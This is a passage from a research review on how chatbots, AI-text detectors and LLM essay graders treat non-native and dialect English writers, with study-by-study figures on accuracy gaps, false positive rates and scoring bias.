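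The largest loss, 46.3 points, was on WinoGrande, a test where each question has two possible answers. Random guessing would score 50%, but all seven models averaged less than that on the beginners' version, so the rewriting probably damaged the questions or disrupted the format of the answers.

A second model checked whether each rewrite kept the original meaning, but human annotators found that about one in six of the rewrites it accepted did not. In a maths problem about cars, the rewriting produced "He sells 20% this one", which would also confuse a human reader. These results therefore probably overstate the disadvantage to learners. The one-point gap in Reusens and colleagues' study probably understates it for anyone below an advanced level. Neither study tests a large number of requests written by intermediate learners.

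### Formal and indirect requests

Writers with perfect grammar can also be at a disadvantage. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested email assistants, including one that used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, a much newer model than those in most of these studies. A language model rewrote each request in several styles, and automatic checks rejected versions that changed what the user wanted. The formal versions used complete sentences, standard punctuation and no contractions. The indirect versions only hinted at what the user needed. Separate software produced the dialect versions by applying documented grammatical rules.

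The table shows gpt-5.6-terra's score on the original requests and how many points it lost or gained with each rewrite. In the first test, the model has to answer questions about an email archive. In the other two, ToolTalk and WorkBench, it has to carry out tasks. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Version of the request | Questions about emails | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
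| Original (score) | 92.8 | 52.7 | 90.7 |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9* | −12.2* |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Indirect | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |
| Indian English | −3.9* | −14.7* | −1.9 |
| Singapore English | −2.6* | −8.7* | −7.0* |
| Nigerian English | −2.7* | −6.8 | −0.4 |
| Black South African English | −2.7* | 0.0 | −0.7 |

Formal wording hardly affected answers to questions, but it lowered scores by more than 12 points on tasks that required the assistant to act. The assistants mainly left out required actions and did not take more wrong actions. Users can easily miss these omissions because the reply may still read well.

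Of these experiments, the one by Chen and colleagues comes closest to testing a formal convention of the kind that Indian and Kenyan schools teach. A letter that builds up to "I would be grateful for your kind consideration" is both formal and indirect. But the experiment used a generic formal style and did not test real letters from any country.

The two task benchmarks are also small, with 50 conversations and 90 tasks. On ToolTalk, even a concise rewrite meant to be neutral lowered the score by 9 points, so some of the losses there may come from rewording the request in any way. The dialect versions are a deliberate worst case, because the software applied its rules as densely as it could, while few Nigerians put every distinctive feature of Nigerian English into one email.

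### Reasoning and facts in African American and West African English

Having speakers of a dialect rewrite the requests avoids caricaturing it. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, maths, logic and planning. Other people then checked that the rewrites kept the original numbers and conditions. GPT-4o solved 83.2% of the problems in standard English and 71.6% in African American English. For o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, the figures were 89.2% and 86.6%.

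About four-fifths of GPT-4o's drop came from the 240 planning problems, which involve working out how long a set of steps takes when some can happen at the same time. Its score on those fell from 78.3% in standard English to 31.2%. When the researchers told it to think step by step, the two scores were 76.2% and 66.2%, and the gap across all the problems shrank from 11.6 points to 4.3. Telling models to first rephrase the question in standard English improved their results but did not bring them up to their usual level on the standard versions.

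The researchers tested whether the models did worse simply because the text was unfamiliar. They added typos to the standard questions until their *perplexity*, or unpredictability to a model, matched that of the dialect versions. The larger models still did worse on the dialect versions. Applying grammatical rules with software also hurt performance less than the speakers' own rewriting, which changed phrasing as well as grammar, so artificial dialect does not always exaggerate the problem. In one case, GPT-4o read "you gon' write a python function" as a general remark and ignored the required function name.

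*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) also reports gaps between standard and African American English, including in how sophisticated the models' reasoning is. It finds that these gaps persist in larger and better-trained models.

The evidence of bias is weaker for simple factual questions. In *That Ain’t Right*, Coggins, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) put 100 trivia-style questions to three chatbots in standard American English, African American English and West African Pidgin. African American English made no significant difference for any of the chatbots. With Pidgin, the error rate rose from 54% to 64% for GPT-4o-mini and from 56% to 69% for Grok 2, while Gemini's smaller rise was not significant. One model misread the interjection "Chai" in a question about NASA as a scientist's name.

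With so few questions, a handful of different answers could change these results. The statistical test also treated the error rate in standard English as if it were known exactly. Software produced the translations, although a speaker reviewed them. The Pidgin results are weak evidence about people who write Nigerian English.

### A shopping assistant

In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus. They took questions that Amazon had suggested or had reported shoppers asking, and used software to convert them into Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They also made versions without capitals, without punctuation and with typos, which brought the total to 720 prompts. They typed each prompt into the app by hand and recorded whether the answer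 was unsure or wrong.

The researchers created their own prompts because existing pairs of texts often differ in more than dialect. In a well-known set of tweets, crowdworkers had "translated" African American English into standard English. More than 10% of the original tweets contained more swear words than their standard versions, so a model might react to the swearing rather than the dialect.

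Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the same questions in standard English. It also gave more unsure answers when the questions were in Indian or Singaporean English. Typos made its answers worse, especially for the non-standard versions. The difference was not significant for Appalachian or Chicano English, but the software used to convert the questions left many of the Chicano English ones unchanged, so that comparison was a weak test.

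Harvey and colleagues point out that software-made prompts can show bias against a kind of text but not against the people whose English it imitates. One of their results, though, barely depends on how realistic the dialect was. When a question about a product began with "is", as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered wrongly 6 times out of 108. Without that word, as in "This jacket machine washable?", it failed 25 times out of 36, searching for other products without answering the question. Leaving out "is" is a regular feature of African American and Singaporean English, and many other people do it when typing quickly. The researchers suggest that training Rufus to handle this pattern could greatly improve its service to speakers of both varieties.

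## AI-text detectors tested on human writing

If an AI-text detector flags a student's essay, she may have to prove that she wrote it. Her risk depends on the detector's *false positive rate*, the share of human-written texts that it labels as AI-written.

Reported false positive rates for non-native writers range from 0% to 100%, mainly because researchers tested very different detectors. In the best-known test, from early 2023, seven detectors flagged most of the essays by English learners. Two leading commercial detectors from 2026 flagged almost none of the application essays written before ChatGPT came out.

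### Perplexity

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. A detector can run a model over a finished text and look up how likely each word was, given the words before it. Perplexity turns these probabilities into a single number. For a text of N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a text begins "The tea was" and continues "too hot to drink", and the model gives those last four words probabilities of 1/8, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/2. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. It would be the same if each word had been one of four equally likely options. If the writer had used "gulp" instead of "drink", and the model gave that word a probability of 1/32, the product would be 1/4,096 and the perplexity would be 8.

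These probabilities are invented, and one word matters much less in a 400-word essay. But if a writer nearly always picks the most common word, the whole text will have low perplexity. Mistakes raise perplexity, which is why Lin and colleagues could use typos to make standard English less predictable. A learner's English may therefore combine predictable vocabulary with unpredictable errors.

Perplexity also depends on the model used to measure it and on that model's training data. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch explains that text from a model's own training data tends to be unusually predictable to that model. This may be why a detector labeled a passage from a 2019 book by the science blogger Janelle Shane as machine-written with 98.7% confidence.

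### How detectors decide

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, sort detectors into three families.

*Statistical detectors* use a language model's word probabilities more or less directly. One averages the probabilities, while another checks how high the model ranked each word among its predictions. If the words are predictable enough, the detector labels the text as AI-written.

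*Zero-shot detectors*, so called because they are not trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing, also use probabilities. They usually compare them with a baseline, because some subjects are more predictable than others. Binoculars compares the probabilities that two different language models give to the same words. Fast-DetectGPT checks whether the words in a text are more probable than the alternatives a model might have chosen in their place.

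*Trained classifiers* learn from many texts labelled as human or AI-written, picking up whatever features separate the two groups. These might include vocabulary, punctuation and sentence structure, but the developers may not know which matter most. If the human examples include few essays by English learners, or few official letters from India, the classifier has little chance to learn that people write that way.

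All these detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is labeled AI-written. A lower threshold catches more AI-written essays but also flags more people who did their own work. Two schools using the same detector with different thresholds could have very different false positive rates.

Some other methods depend less on style. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, describes watermarking, in which a developer makes a model favour certain words so that software can later recognise the pattern. This works only if the developer cooperates, and paraphrasing can remove the watermark. Keystroke records can also help, since people pause, backtrack and revise while they write. Hao warns against asking a chatbot whether AI wrote an essay. This is the easiest method for a teacher, but it makes many errors, both flagging human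 writing as AI and missing AI writing.

### Seven detectors and 91 learners' essays

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) compared the results of seven widely used detectors on two sets of essays. One set was 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The other was 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13 or 14 years old.

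On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one. The TOEFL average became the best-known number in the debate through coverage such as Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’*, which reports the journal version's figure of 61.3%.

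The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. To test whether simple vocabulary caused the false flags, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average share of essays flagged fell from 61.2% to 11.8%. They then asked it to simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, and the share rose from 5.2% to 56.7%.

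The result for the TOEFL essays is stronger evidence than the result for the American essays. ChatGPT had reworded the American essays, so a detector that flagged them was partly right. But ChatGPT had also reworded the TOEFL essays, and this made them less likely to be flagged, because the detectors were responding to the vocabulary.

The same technique also helped AI-written essays evade the detectors. The researchers had ChatGPT write 31 college application essays, then rewrite them in more literary language. The highest detection rate fell from 100% to 13%. These detectors were therefore more likely to flag an honest learner with a small vocabulary than someone who had ChatGPT write an essay and then make it more literary.

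### Objections to the 2023 study

Liang and colleagues called their work a pilot study and acknowledged that the samples were small. A bigger problem is that the two groups differed in much more than their first language, since one was preparing for or taking a language test and the other was made up of young adolescents writing school assignments. TOEFL candidates often learn stock phrases for introductions and conclusions, which would make their essays predictable even if their English were excellent. A fairer comparison would have used native speakers answering the same questions under the same conditions.

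The researchers also looked for the pattern in the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference, all submitted before ChatGPT came out. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.035), and the researchers didn't report whether detectors flagged those abstracts more often.

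Most of the seven detectors also relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The study is good evidence that schools should not have used those products on learners' essays in 2023, but it can't show how a different detector performs today.

*The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports another objection, from Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to schools and universities. The company said its own detector had a significantly higher false positive rate for non-native writers only on texts of under 300 words, the minimum length it recommended. Smith and colleagues noted that the TOEFL essays were shorter than the American ones.

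Text length plausibly affects detectors' results. Chambers and Kelley ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI had released in 2019, and it flagged shorter posts more often. But the claim about non-native writers comes from Turnitin itself, which also concedes a bias on short texts, and many homework answers and scholarship statements are shorter than 300 words.

### Detectors built for one exam

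The main contrary finding comes from ETS, which runs the TOEFL and the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. In a study published in 2024, Yang Jiang and colleagues at ETS built their own detectors, which identified GRE essays written by ChatGPT with close to 100% accuracy and showed no bias against non-native writers.

The GRE is an unusually easy setting for a detector. The questions are fixed, everyone writes under supervision with the same time limit, and ETS has a huge supply of real essays by native and non-native candidates. Hao, who works at ETS, points out that these conditions let researchers measure false positives properly. A university that buys a general detector must apply it to lab reports, reflective diaries and history essays, usually without comparable human examples.

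Still, the result shows that the bias is avoidable and suggests that perplexity need not be unfair in itself. Hao measured the perplexity of GRE essays with the old GPT-2 model and trained classifiers on the results. Each classifier was very good at separating human essays from those of the language model it had been trained to detect, even when that model was a recent one such as GPT-5. Fairness depends on whose essays the developer uses to decide how predictable a human writer can be. However, each test included only 100 human essays, too few to tell a false positive rate of 1% from one of 0.1%.

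### Manuscripts before and after editing

Park and colleagues compared matched pairs of documents rather than different groups of people. They obtained 135,389 documents that non-native writers had sent to Wordvice, an editing company, between 2018 and 2025, along with the versions its native-speaking editors returned. Any change in a detector's score therefore had to come from the editing.

Just over half of the documents were academic papers, and 37.6% were admissions documents, such as application essays. The editors corrected grammar and improved wording. In a typical document, the characters they added and deleted amounted to 17.5% of the original length. Company rules banned them from using AI to rewrite text but allowed them to check grammar with it.

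The researchers ran 13 publicly available detectors on the documents. The table gives false positive rates for the 104,752 documents from 2018 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT.

| Detector | Family | Original flagged | Edited version flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Statistical | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Entropy | Statistical | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GLTR | Statistical | 99.8% | 99.9% |
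| Log-likelihood | Statistical | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Zero-shot | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| LastDE+ | Zero-shot | 19.5% | 26.4% |
| DiVeye | Zero-shot | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| BiScope | Zero-shot | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | Zero-shot | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | Zero-shot | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 75.8% | 70.1% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 21.9% | 8.9% |

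The paper reports different rates for some detectors in another table, where RADAR flags 88.3% of the originals and Binoculars flags 0.0%. The overall pattern is the same in both tables. Binoculars would almost certainly not have flagged a researcher's paper, while RoBERTa almost certainly would have.

Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ rated the polished versions as more likely to be AI-written than the originals, while MAGE rated them as much less likely. More editing generally meant a bigger shift. MAGE's score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.03 for the most lightly edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 for the most heavily edited fifth. But the amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation in how scores changed, so an author could not have predicted how editing would change their score.

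The false positive rates need more caution. The detectors produce different kinds of numbers, and Park and colleagues converted each to a scale from 0 to 1 and counted everything above 0.5 as AI-written. For the log-likelihood detector, this cutoff corresponds to a perplexity of about 148. Most fluent English is far more predictable to a language model than that, so this version of the detector would flag almost anything, whoever wrote it. The rates near 100% for statistical detectors probably result more from the conversion than from non-native writing.

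The changes in score are better evidence because they don't depend on the cutoff the researchers chose. But the study can't show bias against non-native writers because it has no comparison group of native speakers. It also includes no commercial detectors. Co-author Gahye Jeong works at Wordvice, which sells the kind of editing the study examined, although the mixed results don't obviously favor the company.

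### Commercial detectors in 2025 and 2026

Detector companies report excellent accuracy figures for their own products. Pangram's home page, *AI Detector*, advertises "99.9%+ Accuracy". But an accuracy figure combines false positives and false negatives, and it doesn't give the error rate for any particular group of writers.

Independent researchers have largely confirmed that Pangram makes few errors. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested Pangram, GPTZero, OriginalityAI and an open RoBERTa detector on a large collection of human and AI-written texts. The commercial detectors did better than the open one. Pangram had almost no false positives and missed almost no AI-written text. Its performance largely held up on passages under 50 words. It was the only detector that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without missing much more AI writing.

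A low overall rate of false flags could still hide a higher rate for a minority of writers. If non-native writers produced 5% of the texts and received all the false flags, an overall rate of 0.1% would mean a rate of 2% for them. The abstract of Jabarian and Imas's paper gives no separate figure for non-native writers.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) compares the groups. The researchers obtained 7,462 applications submitted between 2020 and 2025 to a public policy master's programme in the United States. About half of the applicants came from universities outside the country. Each applicant submitted at least five essays, mostly of 250 to 500 words. The applications from the first three years date from before ChatGPT or within a day of its release, so the researchers could treat any flag on those essays as a false positive.

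GPTZero and Pangram both label a text as human, AI-written or "mixed", meaning it contains some of each. GPTZero also gives a confidence level. The table shows the lowest and highest annual false positive rates under different rules for what counts as a flag.

| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged | Applicants with at least one flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
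| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

With the strict labels, these rates are far lower than those of 2023. The researchers found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for applicants who had taken the TOEFL or IELTS English tests. This is the most direct evidence here that current commercial products don't share the bias found in the 2023 study.

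But the strict labels produced so few false flags that a moderate difference between groups would be hard to see. The paper's error margins imply that GPTZero's strict label wrongly flagged only about 30 applicants across the three years. People who apply to a competitive American master's programme tend to write English well, so the result may not apply to a first-year student with intermediate English. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its software, though they also checked their main results with Pangram.

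An admissions office that treats Pangram's "mixed" label as proof of cheating would wrongly suspect many more people than one that acts only on the "AI" label. In the year with the highest rate, almost 12% of applicants would have had at least one essay labelled as AI or mixed. That year's deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so a few flags could have been correct, but the rate was already above 6% in the two years before.

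Neither Jabarian and Imas nor Isley and colleagues tested Turnitin, so their results don't show whether its detector is as reliable as the other two. Chambers and Kelley list it among the tools whose advertised accuracy is largely unverified.

High false positive rates are still cited. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a review of research on medical students, gives a median rate of 55.7% for non-native writers across six studies, compared with 3.2% for native speakers. It concludes that a non-native student is about 17 times more likely to be falsely accused on a single submission. That may have been true of the detectors in those studies, but it does not hold for detectors in general. GPTZero and Pangram had false positive rates far below 55.7% on the admissions essays.

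### Human writing with AI edits

These low rates apply to texts that people wrote without AI. Many non-native writers now have a chatbot correct their own drafts, or write in their first language and have the text translated.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports tests on published abstracts that AI had edited. Pangram flagged 64–80% of the lightly edited ones and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. More than 96% of AI rewrites escaped both detectors after the researchers had processed them further to make them seem human. In *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, Du and Koga (2025) discuss an experiment in which Wang and colleagues tested detectors on letters to scientific journals. The detectors classified 97–100% of the originals as human, but flagged 75–85% after ChatGPT had polished them.

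Whether these flags are errors depends on the rules. They are correct if a university bans all use of AI, but if it allows help with grammar, the detector is flagging permitted behaviour, and will do so more often for the students who need that help most. A detector can therefore cause more trouble for non-native writers even if it is equally accurate for native and non-native writers.

Raw flag rates are a poor measure of bias today because they also include essays written with AI. In the 2025 admissions round, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. Isley and colleagues had found no such gap in false positives before ChatGPT, so the most likely reason is that international applicants were using AI more.

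### What the rates mean for 1,000 essays

A teacher cannot work out from the false positive rate alone how likely it is that a flagged student cheated, because the likelihood also depends on the share of students who used AI (the base rate).

Suppose a college receives 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100 and students wrote 900. Its detector catches 90 of the 100 AI-written essays. The table shows the results at three false positive rates: the average from the 2023 study, and two closer to what researchers found for the commercial detectors. The last column repeats the calculation for a class where AI wrote only 20 of the 1,000 essays and the detector catches 18.

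| False positive rate | Honest students flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are correct | Share correct if AI wrote only 20 essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 549 | 639 | 14% | 3% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 91% | 65% |
| 0.1% | about 1 | about 91 | 99% | 95% |

At a false positive rate of 61%, the detector barely distinguishes honest students' essays from AI-written ones, because it flags the former at two-thirds the rate of the latter. At 1%, most flags are correct, but in a class where fewer students cheat, about one in three would still be wrong. This is part of the reason some universities have stopped using detectors. At 0.1%, a flag is strong evidence, though a university that checks 100,000 student-written essays a year would still wrongly flag about 100 of them.

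A student's risk of being falsely flagged grows with each essay. If each essay has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, a student who submits 40 essays during a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false flag. At 0.1% per essay, the chance is about 4%.

The admissions data give little sign that Pangram repeatedly flagged the same students, as it might if their natural style resembled a chatbot's. In the worst year, it labelled 2.8% of essays as AI or mixed. If those flags had fallen at random, about 13% of applicants with five essays would have had at least one. The actual figure was 11.9%, so the errors were spread across many applicants.

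### Plain prose and polished prose

People who say that detectors are unfair to non-native writers often combine two explanations that predict opposite errors.

One explanation is that detectors flag plain prose because it is predictable. A learner in Seoul with a limited English vocabulary would then be at risk, and richer wording would make her safer. Another is that detectors flag polished, formal prose because it resembles a chatbot's. In that case, the learner's mistakes would make her less likely to be flagged. The risk would fall on someone like Olang', whose Kenyan teachers rewarded elaborate vocabulary and a neat conclusion, so advice that helps one of these writers could harm the other.

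The 2023 study supports the first explanation for the detectors of that time, since richer vocabulary sharply reduced flags. The second fits Callison-Burch's comments to NPR that the word "delve", frequent em dashes, ideas in groups of three and sentences that open with "notably" can all contribute to a flag. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, told NPR that she had stopped using the em dash, which she learned in journalism school, after detection tools flagged her work. Her case suggests that the problem can affect anyone whose profession taught them a style that chatbots also use.

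There is also some evidence that detectors react to more than predictability. Chambers and Kelley compared posts from autism forums on Reddit with posts from general ones. The detector flagged 1.9% of the autism forum posts and 1.5% of the others, even though the autism forum posts were slightly less predictable on average. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for perplexity and length. However, the gap is small, and they could not confirm which posters were autistic.

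In the editing study, the two explanations don't match neatly with the types of detector. Human polishing slightly raised the AI scores from all four statistical detectors, probably because correcting a mistake usually replaces an unlikely word with a likely one. Two of the three trained classifiers, MAGE and RADAR, gave the polished versions lower scores. Both results are the opposite of what one might expect. They show that polished prose can be predictable too, and that a classifier does not necessarily mistake it for a chatbot's.

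OpenAI's 2019 RoBERTa detector flagged fewer than 2% of the Reddit posts in one study but 93% of the manuscripts sent to Wordvice in another. The manuscripts were much more formal than the posts, which suggests that formality may matter a great deal, at least for old detectors. However, non-native speakers had written all of the manuscripts, and the two teams may have set up the software differently. Testing the detector on academic papers by native speakers would help to show whether the formality or the writers' English was responsible.

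There is hardly any direct evidence on how detectors treat formal Indian, Nigerian or Kenyan English. Liang's 2026 dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, which reprints the 2023 study, describes detectors as disadvantaging "writers of non-dominant language varieties". But the TOEFL essays came from learners on a Chinese forum, not from speakers of an established variety such as Nigerian English. The studies of edited manuscripts and admissions essays don't report results for these varieties either. Researchers could test the second explanation by running Kenyan school compositions and Indian official letters from before 2022 through current commercial detectors, alongside British or American texts of the same kind.

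## Language models as graders and judges of people's writing

Language models can also grade an essay or assess the writer of an email. These judgements are harder to check than an AI-text detector's result, which can be compared with who actually wrote the text, because an essay has no objectively correct score. Researchers either compare a model's scores with those of trained human raters or use matched pairs of texts to test whether the language changes the model's judgement.

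### 12,100 essays in three bands

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, used a version of Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 to score 12,100 TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007, with 1,100 essays from speakers of each of eleven first languages. Gayed had fine-tuned the model (trained it further for this task) on 480 other TOEFL essays and the scores human raters had given them. The model scored each essay from 0 to 5 in half-point steps.

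ETS's raters used a similar scale, but the public data give only three bands: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) and high (4 to 5). The model put 77.8% of the essays in the same band as the raters and was off by two bands on only two essays.

Gayed compared only essays that the raters had put in the same band, because the groups' essays were spread differently across the bands. The raters put 61.2% of the German speakers' essays in the high band but only 17.1% of the Japanese speakers', so even a perfectly fair grader would give the German speakers higher marks on average. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because the model was most accurate on medium essays and the Japanese speakers had written many more of those. It agreed with the raters on 76.5% of the German speakers' essays and 79.1% of the Japanese speakers'.

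In every band, the model gave higher scores to essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to those by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gap was smallest for low essays, at 0.21 points, and wider for medium ones (0.33) and high ones (0.30).

Of the 500 East Asian essays that the raters had judged low, the model rated 330 (66.0%) low and 170 medium. Of the 321 European essays judged low, it rated 155 (48.3%) low, 164 medium and two high. The model was therefore more accurate on the East Asian essays in this band, but only because it overrated fewer of them. In the high band, where any mistake lowers the writer's rating, the model agreed with the raters on about 79% of the European essays and 56% of the East Asian ones.

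In the table, the offset is how many standard deviations the model scored a group's essays above or below the average for their band.

| First language | Essays that raters put in the high band | Share of those that the model also rated high | Offset within bands | Essays in the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2% | 85.6% | +0.55 | 26 |
| French | 41.8% | 79.3% | +0.32 | 23 |
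| Hindi | 58.4% | 79.8% | +0.29 | 13 |
| Spanish | 41.6% | 75.1% | +0.11 | 52 |
| Turkish | 35.8% | 74.4% | −0.01 | 9 |
| Italian | 28.5% | 70.6% | −0.01 | 5 |
| Telugu | 31.5% | 68.6% | −0.10 | 7 |
| Chinese | 25.0% | 57.5% | −0.23 | 83 |
| Arabic | 18.1% | 59.3% | −0.24 | 30 |
| Japanese | 17.1% | 51.6% | −0.34 | 50 |
| Korean | 23.0% | 57.7% | −0.34 | 56 |

The division between Europe and East Asia is only approximate. Italian speakers got no advantage, while Hindi speakers got a larger one than Spanish speakers. Speakers of Telugu, another Indian language, came out slightly below average, so these results don't show a penalty for Indian writers in general. They also don't show how the model treats native speakers, since native speakers wrote none of the essays.

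### Better essays or a biased grader

Gayed found no sign that the offsets arose because the fine-tuning data included more essays from some groups than others. Chinese speakers had written the most fine-tuning essays of the eleven groups, yet the model scored them below average. Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost the same number, but their offsets had opposite signs. Across the eleven languages, the correlation between the number of fine-tuning essays and the offset was −0.43, which was not statistically significant and was in the wrong direction for this explanation. Gayed's check didn't cover the much larger body of text that Google originally used to train Gemma.

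Two explanations remain. The bands may be too coarse to show real differences in quality. For example, if the medium essays by German speakers were mostly 3.5s and those by Japanese speakers mostly 2.5s, an accurate grader would score the German speakers higher within the band. Or traces of the writer's first language, such as typical errors or the order of an argument, may affect the model's scores in ways that the TOEFL's marking criteria don't justify.

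The table gives some support to the idea that the offsets reflect real differences in writing quality within each band. The languages rank almost the same by offset as by share of essays in the high band (rank correlation about 0.96), as one would expect if the groups with the largest share of strong writers also had stronger writers within each band. But a biased model could produce the same order. If it had learned that English with traces of German usually earns a high mark, it might give a borderline essay by a German speaker the higher mark. ETS's original half-point scores, or new human ratings of a sample, would help to separate the two explanations.

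An earlier study found a similar advantage for German speakers. As Gayed reports, Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and tested it on 880 essays from the same collection, 220 each by speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. Their model was more lenient than the human raters towards all four groups, and most lenient towards German speakers. It rated all four of the low-scoring essays by German speakers as medium.

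Two unrelated models favoured the same group, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of Gemma. This doesn't show that the favouritism is unfair, because both studies used the same collection of essays and its coarse bands. Liu, Qi and Lu also fine-tuned their model on other essays written by the same four groups in response to the same eight questions, and they did not compare the groups within bands.

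### Essays by American students

A teacher is more likely to paste an essay into a chatbot than to fine-tune a model. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of use in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*. They gave GPT-4o 5,592 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, including 561 by non-native speakers. They asked it to score each essay and, in a separate session, to guess whether the student was a native speaker.

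GPT-4o nearly always guessed whether the writer was a native speaker, and it was right about 82% of the time. But native speakers had written 90% of the essays, so answering "native" every time would have been more accurate. The model beat that strategy on only one of the six topics, distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native.

When GPT-4o had correctly guessed whether a student was a native English speaker, its scores were further from the human raters' for non-native students than for native speakers, by about 0.21 points on a six-point scale. When it had guessed wrongly or was unsure, its scores were slightly closer to the human raters' for non-native students than for native speakers.

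This doesn't show that recognising a student as non-native made the scoring worse. GPT-4o may have recognised mainly the students whose English was furthest from a native speaker's, and their essays may be harder to score. The pattern was reversed for essays on mandatory extracurricular activities. We also can't tell from the size of the errors whether the students' marks were too low or too high.

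Yang and colleagues knew of only one earlier fairness test of a model that scored essays from instructions alone. In that test, Yancey and colleagues found that GPT-4's bias did not vary significantly with the writer's gender or first language.

### Opinions of people who write in Japanese

Essay marks are meant to measure writing, but Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026), in *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, asked people and models to judge the writer. Learners of Japanese whose first languages were English, Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish had written emails asking for a recommendation letter, asking for a deadline extension or turning down a request. Native speakers had rewritten the same emails, which gave the researchers matched pairs.

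The researchers collected usable ratings from 1,536 native Japanese speakers, who each read one email and rated its writer on nine statements, using a five-point scale. Three statements concerned fluency, three concerned status (whether the writer seemed intelligent, competent and educated) and three concerned solidarity (whether the writer seemed approachable, trustworthy and considerate). Six language models then rated 145 pairs of emails on the same statements. Neither the people nor the models were told anything about the writers.

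People rated the learners 1.11 points lower than the native writers on fluency, 0.57 lower on status and 0.49 lower on solidarity. All six models also rated the learners significantly lower on all three. The models' gaps were generally smaller than the human ones, but GPT-5.4's gap was close to the human one on fluency (0.95) and slightly larger on status (0.62). The models' gaps were most clearly smaller on solidarity, where none exceeded 0.38.

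The learners' Japanese probably was less fluent, so a lower fluency rating is hardly evidence of prejudice. The other gaps are more troubling, since a grammatical mistake in a request for a deadline extension doesn't make the sender less intelligent or trustworthy. Part of the solidarity gap may still be reasonable, because a native speaker rewriting a clumsy request might also make it more polite, which would give the reader some reason to find the writer more considerate.

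The models' bias may also look weaker than it is because they gave higher ratings overall and used a narrower part of the scale, which shrinks every gap in ratings. A school or employer that ranked people by these ratings would still put many learners below native speakers.

The models also rated learners differently depending on their first language, while the human ratings showed no significant difference. Orita and colleagues suggest that the models respond to details of the text, while people react to the writer as a foreigner. However, each email had only about four human ratings, all from different people, so small differences between groups of learners would have been hard to detect.

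A study of another language can test whether the bias depends on the special position of English. Models learn from a great deal of American English, which also has worldwide prestige, and either fact might explain why they are biased against other kinds of English. Neither explains why they rated learners of Japanese lower, including those whose first language was English. The penalty for learners therefore seems to extend beyond English, although its size in Japanese is weak evidence of its size in English.

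### The matched-guise method

Sociolinguists measured attitudes toward languages and dialects long before language models existed. In a *matched-guise* experiment, people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers' personalities. In the strictest version, one person makes both recordings without the listeners knowing, so a difference in ratings can't come from differences between speakers' voices.

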